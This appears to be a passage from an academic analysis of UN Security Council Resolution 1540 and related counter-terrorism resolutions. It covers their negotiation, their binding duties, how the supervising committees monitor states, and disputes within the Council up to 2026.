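The sponsors revised the draft three times. The table compares the main complaints with the text the Council adopted six days after the debate.

| Complaint | Raised by | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Six months is too short for the supervising committee | Canada, Spain, the European Union | Up to two years |
| States cannot report within 90 days | Thailand | First report within six months |
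| States might have to join or obey treaties they have rejected | India, Pakistan | References to treaties limited to those "to which they are parties" |
| The binding parts need to be clearly marked | Pakistan | Binding paragraphs grouped together as 1 to 5 |
| Chapter VII should cover three paragraphs at most | Brazil, Algeria, Benin | No change |
| Disarmament belongs among the operative paragraphs | Non-Aligned Movement, Austria | Mentioned only in the preamble |
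| The duties should be temporary, or give way to a treaty | Egypt, Nigeria, Namibia, Switzerland | No end date for the duties and no call for a treaty |

The sponsors made concessions mostly on deadlines, layout and the position of states that had not joined the treaties. They kept everything that made the resolution legislative, including its unlimited duration. The two-year limit applied only to the committee, whose mandate the Council has kept renewing.

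The sponsors had to choose between opposing demands about the treaties. The European Union wanted the Council to ask all states, including non-members, to promote universal membership. Iran complained that the draft did not require non-members to join. India and Pakistan, as nuclear-armed non-members, opposed both demands, and the sponsors sided with them. This probably made the resolution easier to pass but gave up a chance to press the states furthest from the existing rules.

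Sweden asked for the resolution to state unequivocally that anyone who claimed its implementation had violated their rights could go to a national court. The adopted text has no such clause, and neither does Resolution 1373.

### Why the critics voted yes

All fifteen members voted for the resolution on 28 April. Pakistan could not have stopped it, because the draft had seven sponsors on the Council (France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, Britain and the United States) and needed only two more votes, and Angola, Chile, China and Germany had all spoken favourably. But the sponsors badly wanted unanimity because other governments would have to write the text into their own laws, and this gave even a single critic bargaining power.

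After the vote, Pakistan explained why it had supported the resolution, as the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) shows. It said that the resolution did not prescribe specific legislation or oblige any state to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the binding duties were in the first five paragraphs, which the sponsors had grouped together at Pakistan's request. Pakistan added that it had already met most of the requirements and would need to do little more to comply. It also said it would refuse any demand to inspect its nuclear facilities, although the resolution does not provide for inspections.

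Pakistan also welcomed the addition of the word "henceforth" to the preamble, which in its view made clear that the resolution would not apply to past events. Pakistan did not mention Khan by name, but he had confessed on television less than three months earlier and been pardoned, so it had an obvious interest in ruling out retroactive duties. A word in the preamble creates no right by itself, but it can guide the interpretation of the paragraphs that follow.

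Pakistan repeated in the same speech that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". It reconciled this with its vote by treating the resolution as an exceptional measure, limited to non-state actors, that let each state decide the content of its laws. Algeria again stressed that the Council was acting on an exceptional basis. Brazil voted yes because it considered the threat urgent, but maintained that the Council had not needed to put the whole text under Chapter VII. Spain welcomed the consensus because the Council was legislating for everyone.

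So all fifteen members voted for the resolution, but they agreed much less on the Council's power to impose it. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking Stock*, similarly concludes that states generally saw the threat as urgent but did not necessarily agree with the Council's choice of means. Marschik finds that Resolution 1540 provoked much more intense reactions than Resolution 1373. This is probably partly because export controls affect trade and national defence, but governments had also had time to read the draft.

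India, Iran, Egypt, Mexico and Switzerland had no vote. On the eve of the vote, India (2004) sent a letter to the Council's president, who had copies given to the members. In it, India referred to its statement in the debate and presented the draft as a further step in a process it had begun in the General Assembly, where it had sponsored resolutions on keeping these weapons from terrorists. India thus supported the aim while keeping its reservations. It had said in the debate that it would not accept any interpretation that imposed duties from treaties it had not joined, or any outside standards on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction. The second reservation is hard to reconcile with Article 25, because the resolution requires every state to have certain laws.

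### The binding duties

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* opens by affirming that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace and security. This finding, which Chapter VII requires, covers proliferation by anyone, including states.

**Paragraph 1** forbids states to help, in any way, a non-state actor that is trying to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. This is the firmest of the resolution's duties because it has no qualifying adjectives and leaves states no measures to design.

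**Paragraph 2** requires states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from doing those same seven things, in particular for terrorist purposes. The laws must also prohibit attempting, assisting or financing any of them, or taking part as an accomplice. States are to legislate "in accordance with their national procedures", which partly meets Brazil's request that the Council respect the independence of national legislatures. Bush had asked for a resolution to criminalise proliferation, and the American and British ambassadors described this one as doing so, but the paragraph uses the word "prohibit". A law with no criminal penalty would probably not count as "effective", but the Council did not rule out such a law as clearly as it had for terrorist acts in Resolution 1373.

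**Paragraph 3** requires domestic controls to prevent proliferation, including controls over "related materials". It has four parts:

- (a) measures to account for such items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport
- (b) physical protection, such as guards and locked storage
- (c) border controls and policing against illegal trafficking and brokering
- (d) controls on export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, on the financing and transport of such trade, and on who will finally use the goods, with criminal or civil penalties for violations

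Paragraph 3 does not mention non-state actors, so states must control sensitive exports whether the buyer is a terrorist group or a foreign government. Pakistan and Indonesia had some grounds for complaining that the draft went beyond its stated purpose.

Paragraph 5 is a saving clause, a provision that keeps the resolution from changing existing law. The resolution's duties may not be interpreted in a way that conflicts with or alters the rights and obligations of the parties to the three weapons treaties. They also may not be interpreted in a way that alters the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which check compliance with treaty rules.

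Without this clause, Article 103 of the Charter would have given the resolution priority over the treaties if they conflicted. Resolution 1373 contains nothing similar. The clause also partly addresses Iran's complaint that no operative paragraph protected peaceful nuclear technology, since parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty keep their rights to that technology under the treaty. But the clause covers only three treaties, so for its concerns about the law of the sea, Cuba has to rely on the more general requirement, in paragraphs 3(c) and 10, that states act consistently with international law.

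In paragraph 4 the Council creates the 1540 Committee but, as in Resolution 1373, only "calls upon" states to report to it. The remaining paragraphs contain requests, offers of help and a warning that the Council may take further decisions.

### Three definitions and two adjectives

Three terms have definitions in a footnote, which the UN Security Council adopted for the purposes of this resolution only.

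A *non-state actor* is a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Motive does not matter, as Ahlström notes, so the term covers smugglers seeking profit as well as terrorists. It would also cover a government scientist who sells secrets without permission, but not a company building missiles under contract for its country's defence ministry. Official weapons programmes therefore fall outside the prohibitions in paragraphs 1 and 2.

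*Means of delivery* are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems capable of delivering the weapons and "specially designed" to do so. Iran objected that this leaves out fighter aircraft. Ahlström writes that few existing systems apart from nuclear missiles fit the definition, because the other treaties already ban equipment designed to deliver chemical and biological weapons. An ordinary commercial drone would not count, because it was not designed for this purpose.

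*Related materials* are materials, equipment and technology that could be used for such weapons and are covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or national control lists. Ahlström points out that the Council did not identify the treaties or arrangements, or specify whose national list counts. During the debate, Pakistan had insisted that the lists of closed groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not bind states outside them. South Africa had warned that without a common list, each state would control different things, and that the rules could apply to hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics, which handle some of the same materials. The Council responded in paragraph 6 by recognising that national lists are useful and calling on states to develop them when necessary, which is only a request, although the duty to control exports is binding.

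The resolution does not define the weapons themselves. Its operative paragraphs do not name radiological weapons, or "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. In the debate, Singapore's main example of the threat was a man whom the Thai authorities had caught trying to sell caesium-137 for dirty bombs. It is doubtful whether the resolution requires any state to control caesium-137.

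The words "appropriate effective" appear in paragraph 2 and in every part of paragraph 3. "Effective" sounds like something an outsider could test by checking whether a law works, but "appropriate" lets a state answer that its law suits its own circumstances. Switzerland complained before the vote that the phrase was not precise enough. France and Britain presented this openness as an advantage, because the Council would set the goals and each state would choose its own penalties, regulations and practical measures.

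Both descriptions are accurate. The vague wording helped Pakistan and others to accept that the Council was not dictating their laws, and no single export-control statute would have suited 191 countries. But the vagueness also makes a breach hard to prove unless a state has done nothing. New Zealand had warned that if the Council was going to fill the gap, it had to do so tightly, because a loose measure would create a false sense that the problem was solved.

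### A country with no weapons but a busy port

The Philippines, the first speaker in the open debate, said that it had no weapons of mass destruction to proliferate but would have the same obligations as countries that had them. Most UN members were in the same position. For example, a small trading country might have a large container port but no weapons programme or nuclear industry. A local company could import high-strength aluminium tubes from Europe, store them in a free-trade zone and re-export them to a buyer in a third country. The buyer says the tubes are for oil drilling, but they could also be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium.

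Paragraph 1 costs the country nothing, because it was not supporting anyone. Under paragraph 2 it needs a law against private involvement with the weapons, even though nobody there has ever tried to make one. The law has to reach the shipping agent who knowingly moves a weapon and the bank that knowingly finances one. Since tubes are not weapons, most of the work in this case falls under paragraph 3. The country must:

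- keep track of sensitive goods in its warehouses and protect them from theft
- give its customs service the legal power, staff and training to detect suspicious cargo
- regulate brokers, who may arrange a sale without ever touching the goods
- control goods that merely pass through, as well as its own exports
- check who will finally use the goods, and punish violations

Someone also has to put these tubes on a control list. The country may copy the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list without being a member, or write a shorter one. The resolution does not specify what share of containers to open, whether every transit needs a licence or how large the fines should be.

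Singapore described a demanding version of such a system in the debate. Its law on strategic goods had come into force in January 2003, it had joined an American-led programme for screening containers, and in the previous year it had intercepted several shipments of items that could have been used in chemical weapons or missiles. The resolution does not require states to join any screening programme. A poorer country with a port, a short statute, a few trained officers and no interceptions could also claim that its controls were appropriate, and that would be hard to disprove. It could ask for help under paragraph 7, which invites states to offer assistance but does not oblige them to. Egypt had worried that such countries might breach a Chapter VII order because of problems beyond their control.

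Even a well-equipped customs officer might let the tubes through. South Africa told the Council that no buyer would apply for a licence in the name of a terrorist organisation. A buyer would use a front company, and the officer could refuse the shipment only if someone had passed on intelligence about where the goods were really going. Paragraph 3(c) mentions international cooperation "when necessary", but the resolution does not oblige any state to share intelligence.

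## How the two committees supervise states

Under Resolution 1540, states must adopt "appropriate effective" controls, and under Resolution 1373 they must take "necessary steps" against attacks. The Council assigned the Counter-Terrorism Committee and the 1540 Committee to work out what such terms require of a particular country and whether it has done enough. All fifteen Council members sit on both committees, and hired experts do most of the reading and drafting.

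Both committees decide by consensus. Typically a draft circulates among the members and takes effect unless one of them objects before a deadline. Any member can therefore block a letter, a report or an expert's trip, even the ten elected members, who have no veto in the Council.

### A report to the Counter-Terrorism Committee

The Counter-Terrorism Committee began with the reports that Resolution 1373 had requested. Ahlström cites a count of 112 states reporting by the end of 2001. By mid-2003 all 191 UN members had sent at least one report, which is rare for a UN reporting request.

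Each report went to one of three subcommittees. Experts compared the report with the resolution paragraph by paragraph and drafted a letter of questions, which the committee sent in confidence. The state normally had three months to reply. The committee first asked about laws and the machinery for stopping terrorist financing. Once satisfied, it moved on to police, customs and border controls, and then to cooperation with other countries in bringing terrorists to justice.

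A government that answered fully therefore received another letter. The committee received more than 600 reports in its first five years, but fewer states replied in each successive round. Diplomats called this "reporting fatigue". It was worst for small foreign ministries, which also had to report to the committee on the Taliban and al-Qaeda sanctions and, from 2004, to the 1540 Committee. India complained of this repetitive paperwork in the open debate on Resolution 1540.

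The method's second weakness was that even an accurate report might not show whether a state could enforce its laws. A government could describe its border law correctly while its border posts had no computers. The committee had only about ten experts and depended on what governments chose to write.

### CTED and the country visits

In March 2004 the Council tried to deal with both problems through Resolution 1535, which gave the committee a permanent staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED). Hiring was slow, and CTED became fully operational only in December 2005. It has about forty staff, including specialists in criminal law, finance, borders and human rights.

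CTED gradually took over describing each country's position. Its staff filled in a standard assessment from earlier reports and other information, then sent the draft to the government for correction and comment, instead of asking it for another report. This reduced the burden on governments and made countries easier to compare.

The staff could also visit states. They made their first visit, to Morocco, in March 2005 and have made well over a hundred since. The committee chooses the countries, but a visit needs the host's consent. Specialists from other organisations, such as Interpol, often join the team. Over several days the visitors question ministries, prosecutors and bank supervisors, and may inspect an airport or a border crossing. CTED then drafts a report with recommendations, the government comments on it, and the committee approves the final version.

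Naureen Chowdhury Fink took part in such visits as a CTED official and later represented Britain on the committee. In The Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025), she values the visits partly because they make a government's ministries talk to each other. The reports are detailed and follow a consistent approach, though they have grown longer as the Council has added more than 40 resolutions on terrorism since 2001.

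Her account of what happens after a visit is less encouraging. CTED sometimes finishes its report long afterwards, or never. Most reports are closed to the public, and for many years even the UN agencies that might have provided training could not read them. Finland is one of the few states to have published its report. Switzerland, the Philippines, Qatar and a few others have voluntarily told the committee what they did about its recommendations, but they can choose which recommendations to mention. In 2021 the Council asked CTED to review how effective its own visits and recommendations were, but four years later the review was still unavailable to most UN members.

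The committee may need secrecy to gain access, since a government is more likely to let inspectors see a badly run border post if its neighbours will not read about it. But secrecy also prevents anyone outside the committee, including donors deciding where to send money for police training, from checking whether twenty years of visits have changed much.

### How a technical guide filled in the resolution

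CTED needed a common standard to assess countries consistently. In 2009 it issued a technical guide to Resolution 1373, followed in 2017 by an enlarged edition that also covers later resolutions. The guide goes through the resolution paragraph by paragraph and sets out the laws, institutions and practices that an assessor should look for.

Paragraph 1(a) of the resolution, for example, requires states to "prevent and suppress the financing of terrorist acts". Assessors using the guide ask whether the country has a financial intelligence unit (an office that receives and analyses banks' reports of suspicious transactions) and whether banks check who their customers are. They also ask whether anyone supervises informal money-transfer businesses, monitors cash carried across the border, or considers whether terrorists could misuse charities. For paragraph 2(g), on borders and travel documents,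 they ask, among other things, whether border officers can search Interpol's database of stolen passports.

CTED filled in much of the practical detail that the Council had left out of Resolution 1373, drawing on the 1999 financing convention and on standards from specialised bodies, especially the Financial Action Task Force. Most UN members do not belong to the Task Force and had no vote on its recommendations or on Resolution 1373. CTED's staff now assess these states against the two combined.

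The guide is not legally binding, and a state can comply with the resolution in some other way. But a government facing a visit has good reason to treat the guide as the standard it must meet. This is probably better than leaving every ministry to guess what the Council meant. As a result, officials and outside experts supply much of the detail of what a Council order requires in practice, in a document that the Council can revise much more easily than the order itself.

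### A report to the 1540 Committee

States responded more slowly to the 1540 Committee. It began work in June 2004, and states had until 28 October to report. Ahlström records the arrival of the first reports, and later figures come from the committee.

| Date | States that had sent a first report | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2004 (deadline) | 59 | 132 |
| 7 December 2004 | 87 | 104 |
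| 16 December 2005 | 124 | 67 |
| April 2006 | 129 | 62 |
| April 2016 | 176 | 17 |
| March 2026 | 185 | 8 |

In 2006, more than half the states that had not reported were in Africa, and many of the others were small Pacific islands. The states that had reported accounted for most of the world's trade in sensitive goods, so the missing reports mattered less for that trade than one might expect from their number. But Resolution 1540 was meant to cover states with little of this trade too, because smugglers can move to wherever nobody is checking.

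The 1540 Committee has a group of up to nine experts, a limit raised from eight in 2012. The first experts started work in February 2005. When a state submits a report, the experts enter its contents in that state's matrix and add what they find in national legislation and other official sources. They send the draft matrix to the government for comment before the committee approves it. Many of the matrices are public, unlike most CTED assessments.

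For the small trading country whose customs officers had to decide about a shipment of aluminium tubes, the experts look for a law that controls exports and a list of controlled goods that includes the tubes. They look separately for rules on transit, brokering, financing and end users, and for penalties. Most of these questions recur for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so one well-drafted trade law can fill many boxes. An empty box may mean that the country has no such law, or only that nobody has told the experts about it.

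Some early reports showed that governments had misunderstood their duties. Several states thought that an export-control law satisfied paragraph 2, which requires them to prohibit private involvement with the weapons themselves. Others pointed to laws implementing the weapons treaties, which deal mainly with states. Some apparently saw no need to account for or protect sensitive materials because they had none. The committee replied that the resolution created a "direct and binding requirement" for every state. But it described these errors in its 2006 report to the Council without singling out the states that had made them.

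### Matching requests with donors

A state that finds a gap can ask the committee for help. It fills in a form describing what it needs, such as a lawyer to draft a statute, radiation detectors for a port or training for customs officers. The committee passes the request to governments and international organisations that have offered assistance, and one of them may take it up. The committee calls this process "matchmaking" in its documents. It does not finance the work from a fund of its own.

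The results of a state's request for help depend on how clearly it describes its problem and whether a donor is interested. The committee admitted in the UN Security Council's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) that it needed to get better at answering requests that require dedicated funding. According to a UN summary, speakers at the Council meeting that followed complained that requests were often too vague to act on.

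According to a UN press release, the committee's chairman told the Council that it had 33 requests from 24 states before it by August 2025. That is few, given how many countries have large gaps in their matrices. South Korea said at the same meeting that it had helped to pay for a national workshop in Nigeria and a training course in Ethiopia. Such courses are useful, but they don't provide equipment such as scanners for ports that lack them.

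The committee also encourages states to write voluntary national action plans for meeting their binding duties. These plans set out which gaps a state will close and when. The number of states with such a plan rose from 25 in 2016 to 48 in 2025.

### Renewals and reviews

The Council gave the 1540 Committee two years at first and has extended the mandate six times.

| Resolution | Adopted | New end of mandate |
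|---|---|---|
| 1673 | April 2006 | April 2008 |
| 1810 | April 2008 | April 2011 |
| 1977 | April 2011 | April 2021 |
| 2572 | April 2021 | February 2022 |
| 2622 | February 2022 | November 2022 |
| 2663 | November 2022 | November 2032 |

In 2009 the committee began its first comprehensive review of how far states had carried out the resolution, and according to a UN speech it reported to the Council in 2010. The Council then extended the committee's mandate by ten years and ordered two more reviews, one after five years and one before the next renewal.

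For the 2016 review, the 1540 committee held three days of open consultations, at which 59 states spoke. It also collected 259 proposals from 111 governments, organisations and other bodies. The Council responded with Resolution 2325, which asked states and the committee to pay more attention to new technologies and to assistance. Britain regretted that the text gave the committee so few new tools. China warned that measures to promote implementation must not intrude on national sovereignty.

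The next review was due before April 2021. The pandemic delayed it, which led to the two short extensions in the table, and the committee completed it in 2022. The Council then renewed the mandate for another ten years, with a further review due by December 2027.

The Counter-Terrorism Committee has no end date, but its staff's mandate does, and the Council has renewed that mandate every few years since 2007. If a permanent member vetoed the next renewal, the committee would remain but have no staff to make its assessments. A veto of the 1540 Committee's renewal in 2032 would end the committee itself. After either veto, states would still have to carry out their duties under both resolutions.

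### What 64,076 boxes measure

The best-known figure about Resolution 1540 comes from the 2016 review, when the experts had recorded 30,632 of the 64,076 possible measures across all the matrices, or 48 per cent. The total is exactly 332 for each of the 193 UN members, so the matrix for a Pacific island with no nuclear industry apparently lists as many possible measures as the one for France.

The committee found large differences between regions:

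| Regional group | Share of possible measures recorded, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Western European and other states | 85% |
| Eastern Europe | 80% |
| Asia-Pacific | 41% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 39% |
| Africa | 28% |

The committee described the overall figure as an "absolute" increase of about 7 per cent since 2011, which probably means a rise of seven percentage points, from about 41 to 48 per cent. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) describes a global increase of seven per cent in recorded measures, which would imply a smaller rise, from about 45 to 48 per cent. The average state therefore filled somewhere between ten and twenty-five more boxes in five years.

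A filled box in the matrix means that the experts found a relevant law, regulation or official practice, whether or not anyone enforces it. The matrix has columns for enforcement, but these mostly record whether penalties exist and which agency is responsible. They do not show how many containers customs officers opened, how many licences authorities refused or whether a court has ever convicted anyone. By April 2006, 77 states had told the committee they had a legal framework for controlling goods at the border, yet the committee worried that many states lacked the equipment or skills to carry out the full range of checks.

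The total is also hard to interpret because every box counts the same. A rule on accounting for missiles that a state will never own adds as much to its total as a licensing rule for machine tools that its factories regularly export. The matrix may also count rules written for other purposes. Ahlström notes that many measures reported for securing materials were really health or environmental regulations, which may not prevent theft. The total can also rise when the experts find an old law, even if the state has passed no new ones.

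The 1540 Committee states on its matrices that they are not a tool for measuring compliance. Outsiders still use them for that purpose because no other source covers every state. The committee revised the template in 2017, so percentages from before and after that date are hard to compare because they are based on different lists. In 2025 South Korea asked whether the revised template still suited current science and technology.

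The 48 per cent figure is therefore better evidence about legislation than about security, and it does not mean that states were complying with half of the resolution. It is most useful for finding the countries and subjects with hardly any law. In 2016 those gaps were mainly in Africa and in the controls on biological materials.

### Did Resolution 1540 change export controls?

Export controls are the most useful test of the resolution's effect, because the weapons treaties had largely left them to each state. In 2006 the committee found that 80 of the 129 reporting states had some controls on exports related to weapons of mass destruction. Of the reporting states, 69 had penalties for breaking such controls, and 49 checked who would use the goods. Only 16 controlled the financing of such exports, and 9 controlled their transport.

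The resolution was only two years old, so little of this can have resulted from it. Comprehensive controls existed mainly in countries that already belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and similar groups. Singapore's law was also older than the resolution.

Later laws, such as Malaysia's of 2010, are more promising evidence that Resolution 1540 led states to legislate. The Philippines followed in 2015 with an act that names the resolution among the commitments it carries out. The resolution gave officials in such countries a legal reason to ask their parliaments for a law. But these countries may have had other reasons to act. Malaysia passed its law after American pressure and shortly before a nuclear security summit in Washington, and exporters in any country benefit if foreign suppliers trust it with advanced goods. The Philippines took eleven years to pass its law, even though it had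 sponsored the resolution.

Researchers cannot isolate the resolution's effect, because the Council bound every state on the same day and left no unbound states for comparison. They can only compare regions and types of weapon, and those figures suggest that sustained help matters more than the order itself.

In 2006 the committee found that national laws were most developed for chemical weapons. Ahlström attributes this largely to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which had been running a programme to get its members to pass the laws their treaty required. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable organisation. In 2016 states had in place 51 per cent of the possible measures for nuclear weapons, 50 per cent for chemical weapons and 42 per cent for biological weapons, although the same binding paragraphs cover all three.

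Africa's share rose by 10 points between 2011 and 2016, more than the world average. The committee observed that the rise coincided with its closer work with African governments and the African Union. It may have given its own work a little too much credit, because Eastern Europe's share rose just as much from a far higher starting point. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe was running its own programme on the resolution there. Both cases fit the idea that states pass these laws when someone keeps helping and reminding them.

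On this evidence, the resolution probably sped up legislation in many countries and gave many organisations a common agenda. It did not produce anything like uniform controls, and the number of laws passed cannot show whether it has stopped any shipments.

### Supervision without penalties

Neither resolution sets a penalty for states that fail to carry it out, and neither committee can impose one. The committees can ask questions, offer help and report to the Council. The Council could in theory declare a state's failure a threat to the peace and order sanctions, but that would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

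This was partly deliberate. Greenstock told governments early on that the Counter-Terrorism Committee was not a tribunal for judging states, and the sponsors of Resolution 1540 had won votes by promising that it did not authorise enforcement. The consensus rule also makes a harsher approach difficult, because a committee can name an offending state only if all its members agree, including that state's allies and sometimes the state itself.

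Supporters of the soft approach can point to the reporting record. India, Pakistan, Iran and Egypt challenged the Council's right to prescribe laws, but all later reported to the 1540 Committee. According to Security Council Report's *Briefing on the Work of the 1540 Committee* (2026), 157 states have named an official contact for the resolution. Governments might have been much less forthcoming if admitting to an unguarded laboratory could have led to sanctions. Many of the states with the emptiest matrices are also poor, and a fine or a trade ban would not have helped them train customs officers.

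Critics can answer that reporting is the easy part of compliance. Eight states have never sent the 1540 Committee a first report, more than twenty-one years after the deadline, and have faced no consequences. A government that could afford better controls but prefers the business that a lightly regulated port attracts faces no penalty either. Over time the committee has increasingly used terms such as "voluntary" plans and "effective practices". In the debate of August 2025 Russia went further and said it was unacceptable to impose the tasks of "control and oversight" on the committee because they were not among its functions.

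The Financial Action Task Force takes a middle course. It cannot bind states either, but it publishes its assessment of each country and lists those whose rules against money laundering and terrorist financing are seriously deficient. Banks then treat customers from the listed countries with more suspicion, which gives finance ministers a strong reason to get their countries off the list. Poor countries complain, with some justice, that this punishes them for weak administration. But it puts a pressure on states that the Council's two committees have never been able to apply, even though the Task Force's recommendations, unlike the Council's orders, are not legally binding.

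The soft approach therefore seems useful for getting information but weak at changing the behaviour of unwilling governments. Every state remains legally bound to comply, but this makes little practical difference to a state that nobody else is pressing.

### The committees in 2025 and 2026

Both committees have recently struggled to do even their ordinary work. The Counter-Terrorism Committee's difficulties are partly financial. CTED gets its core funding from the UN's regular budget, which is under severe pressure, and the United States, its original sponsor, has called for deeper cuts across the UN. The Global Observatory also describes a loss of political interest. Fink says the Council's long consensus on counter-terrorism ended in 2021 and sees little interest among governments in using the committee actively.

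The Council nevertheless renewed CTED's mandate with little argument about its tasks. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution Extending CTED’s Mandate* (2025) explains that the only real dispute was over the length of the renewal. The United States wanted the mandate to end in March 2028. The other fourteen members wanted the usual four years, and thirteen of them formally objected to the American draft. The members compromised on 5 January 2029, and all fifteen voted for Resolution 2810 on 29 December 2025. The two proposals were less than two years apart, which suggests that the United States wanted an earlier chance to reconsider the office but that no member was ready to close it.

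The 1540 Committee has had sharper disputes. In August 2025 it still had no agreed programme of work for that year. The United States blamed China, accusing it of spreading a false story about the harm export controls do to trade, and China rejected the charge. The United States also accused Russia of keeping the committee's experts away from conferences and training courses, especially those that Western countries sponsored or that dealt with sensitive subjects such as synthetic pathogens. Britain similarly complained of "unwarranted objections" without naming the country responsible.

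This stems from a disagreement about who controls the experts. The United States wants the committee to supervise them less closely, while Russia insists that they act only under its strict direction. Under the present rules, all the members must approve each of the experts' proposals. Russia reasonably argues that states agreed to a committee of governments, not an independent inspectorate. But the experts are the only people in the system who read the laws of all 193 countries, and one member can keep them from meeting the officials who wrote those laws. By March 2026, only six of the nine expert posts were filled.

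A dispute over sanctions on Iran has since left both committees without a chair. Council members settle the chairs of all the Council's subsidiary bodies as a package, and in 2026 they could not agree whether to include a sanctions committee on Iran. Britain, France and the United States hold that the old UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025, along with the committee. Russia and China hold that the sanctions have ended and refuse to recognise the committee. Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026) calls the gap the longest since the Council began recording these appointments in 1979. Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reports that the deadlock was still unresolved on 19 August, when the ten elected members and the five due to join them complained about it in public.

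Meanwhile, the country holding the Council's monthly presidency has stood in as chair for urgent business. Some members apparently do not want the stand-ins to do more than that, because a committee that runs normally would reduce the pressure for a deal. Even so, Britain, as president in February, proposed the 1540 Committee's programme of work for 2026, and the members approved it. They had failed to approve one for much of the previous year, under a regular chair. CTED's deputy head was also still briefing the Council on terrorism on 5 August (UN, 2026). But a regular chair can learn the issues, follow up on promises and persuade a reluctant government to accept a visit, which is hard for a stand-in who serves for a month.

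## Resolutions 2178 and 2396: foreign fighters and airline passenger data

For ten years after Resolution 1540, the Council imposed no new general duties on all states. It returned to the practice in September 2014, a few months after the group calling itself Islamic State (ISIL) had captured Mosul and declared a caliphate across parts of Iraq and Syria. According to an estimate Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon gave the Council, more than 13,000 people from over 80 countries had gone to join ISIL and the al-Nusra Front, an al-Qaeda affiliate. Resolution 2178 required every state to make it a crime to travel abroad for terrorism. Three years later, when many of these fighters were trying to go home, Resolution 2396 required every state to collect and analyse data on airline passengers.

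### A crime of travelling

President Barack Obama chaired the meeting on 24 September 2014, and all fifteen members voted for the American draft. Security Council Report's *Foreign Terrorist Fighters* (2017) counts the definition of a foreign terrorist fighter among the resolution's innovations. The definition covers anyone who travels to a state other than their states of residence or nationality in order to commit, plan, prepare or take part in terrorist acts, or to give or receive terrorist training.

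The binding duties appear in the full text that the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Condemning Violent Extremism* (2014) reproduces. Under paragraph 6, each state must have serious criminal offences that cover:

- travelling, or trying to travel, for any of these purposes, whether the traveller is one of the state's nationals or a foreigner leaving from its territory
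- giving or collecting money for such a journey, intending or knowing that it will be used that way
- organising or otherwise facilitating such a journey, including by recruiting the traveller

Paragraph 8 requires states to refuse entry or transit to anyone if they have credible information that the person is travelling for such a purpose. It does not require them to turn away their own nationals or permanent residents.

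Resolution 1373 had already required states to punish people who plan or prepare terrorist acts, so a country with broad laws may have had little to add. But the Security Council had copied much of that resolution from a treaty, and in 2014 there was no such treaty on foreign fighters. Musmeci therefore regards the duties in Resolution 2178 as entirely new. A treaty followed in October 2015, when the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a protocol with similar offences for signature.

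The definition does not cover people who travel to a state of which they are nationals. A person with both French and Syrian nationality who leaves Paris to join ISIL in Syria therefore falls outside the offence that states must create. The Council addressed this only in the preamble, where it urged states to take appropriate action.

### The critics of 2004 change their tone

More than 100 states backed Resolution 2178, compared with the seven Council members that had sponsored Resolution 1540. Musmeci examined what governments told the Council about this and later resolutions on foreign fighters, and found no objection to the Council's use of legislative powers. Algeria, which in 2004 had denied that the Charter gave the Council a mandate to legislate, called the measures an appropriate international response in 2014. India, which in 2004 had complained of the Council's growing tendency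 to legislate, welcomed "a new legal and normative framework" in 2014.

The setting discouraged objections. The Council voted first and then heard more than fifty speakers, many of them presidents and prime ministers, over about four hours. Few leaders would have used a short speech about ISIL to dispute the meaning of Article 41. The negotiations were private, so any legal doubts diplomats raised there are not on record. Trinidad and Tobago told the Council that states might comply to varying degrees, depending on their capacity. It presented this as a feature of the resolution, although paragraph 6 contains no such allowance.

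Some governments acted quickly. Italy created new offences covering travel, training and financing in the spring of 2015, and by the end of 2017 its courts had issued a few judgments against foreign fighters. Sweden also made terrorist travel a crime.

The Council adopted Resolution 2396 thirteen months after Mirzaei Yengejeh defended his 2016 thesis, which concluded that it was "almost inconceivable" that the Council would make law in this way again. He reasoned that national courts and weak implementation had put the Council's authority in doubt.

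### The four new duties of 2017

By December 2017, ISIL had lost nearly all its territory. France told the Council that about 700 of its nationals and residents were still in Syria and Iraq, and that 245 adults had come back since 2013. The United States drafted Resolution 2396 on returning fighters, 66 states sponsored it, and all fifteen Council members voted for it on 21 December.

Most of *Resolution 2396 (2017)* consists of requests, on subjects from prison conditions to help for returning children. Four of its 51 operative paragraphs impose new binding duties.

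| Paragraph | What every state must do | Limit attached to the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Make airlines supply advance passenger information | Domestic law and international obligations |
| 12 | Develop the ability to collect, process and analyse passenger name records | Full respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms |
| 13 | Develop watch lists or databases of known and suspected terrorists | Domestic and international law, including human rights law |
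| 15 | Develop systems to collect biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images | Domestic law and international human rights law |

In Resolution 2178, the Council only called on states to obtain advance passenger information, and only to find people on its al-Qaeda sanctions list. In Resolution 2396, it ordered them to obtain it and use it to look for all foreign terrorist fighters. Paragraph 12, on passenger name records, is the only one of the four paragraphs that does not refer to domestic law, so a government would find it harder to argue that its own statutes excuse it from that duty.

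The sponsors no longer avoided talking about law-making. In the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2017), the American representative promised countries "new tools and new obligations", and Sweden welcomed the resolution and recognised the obligations it created.

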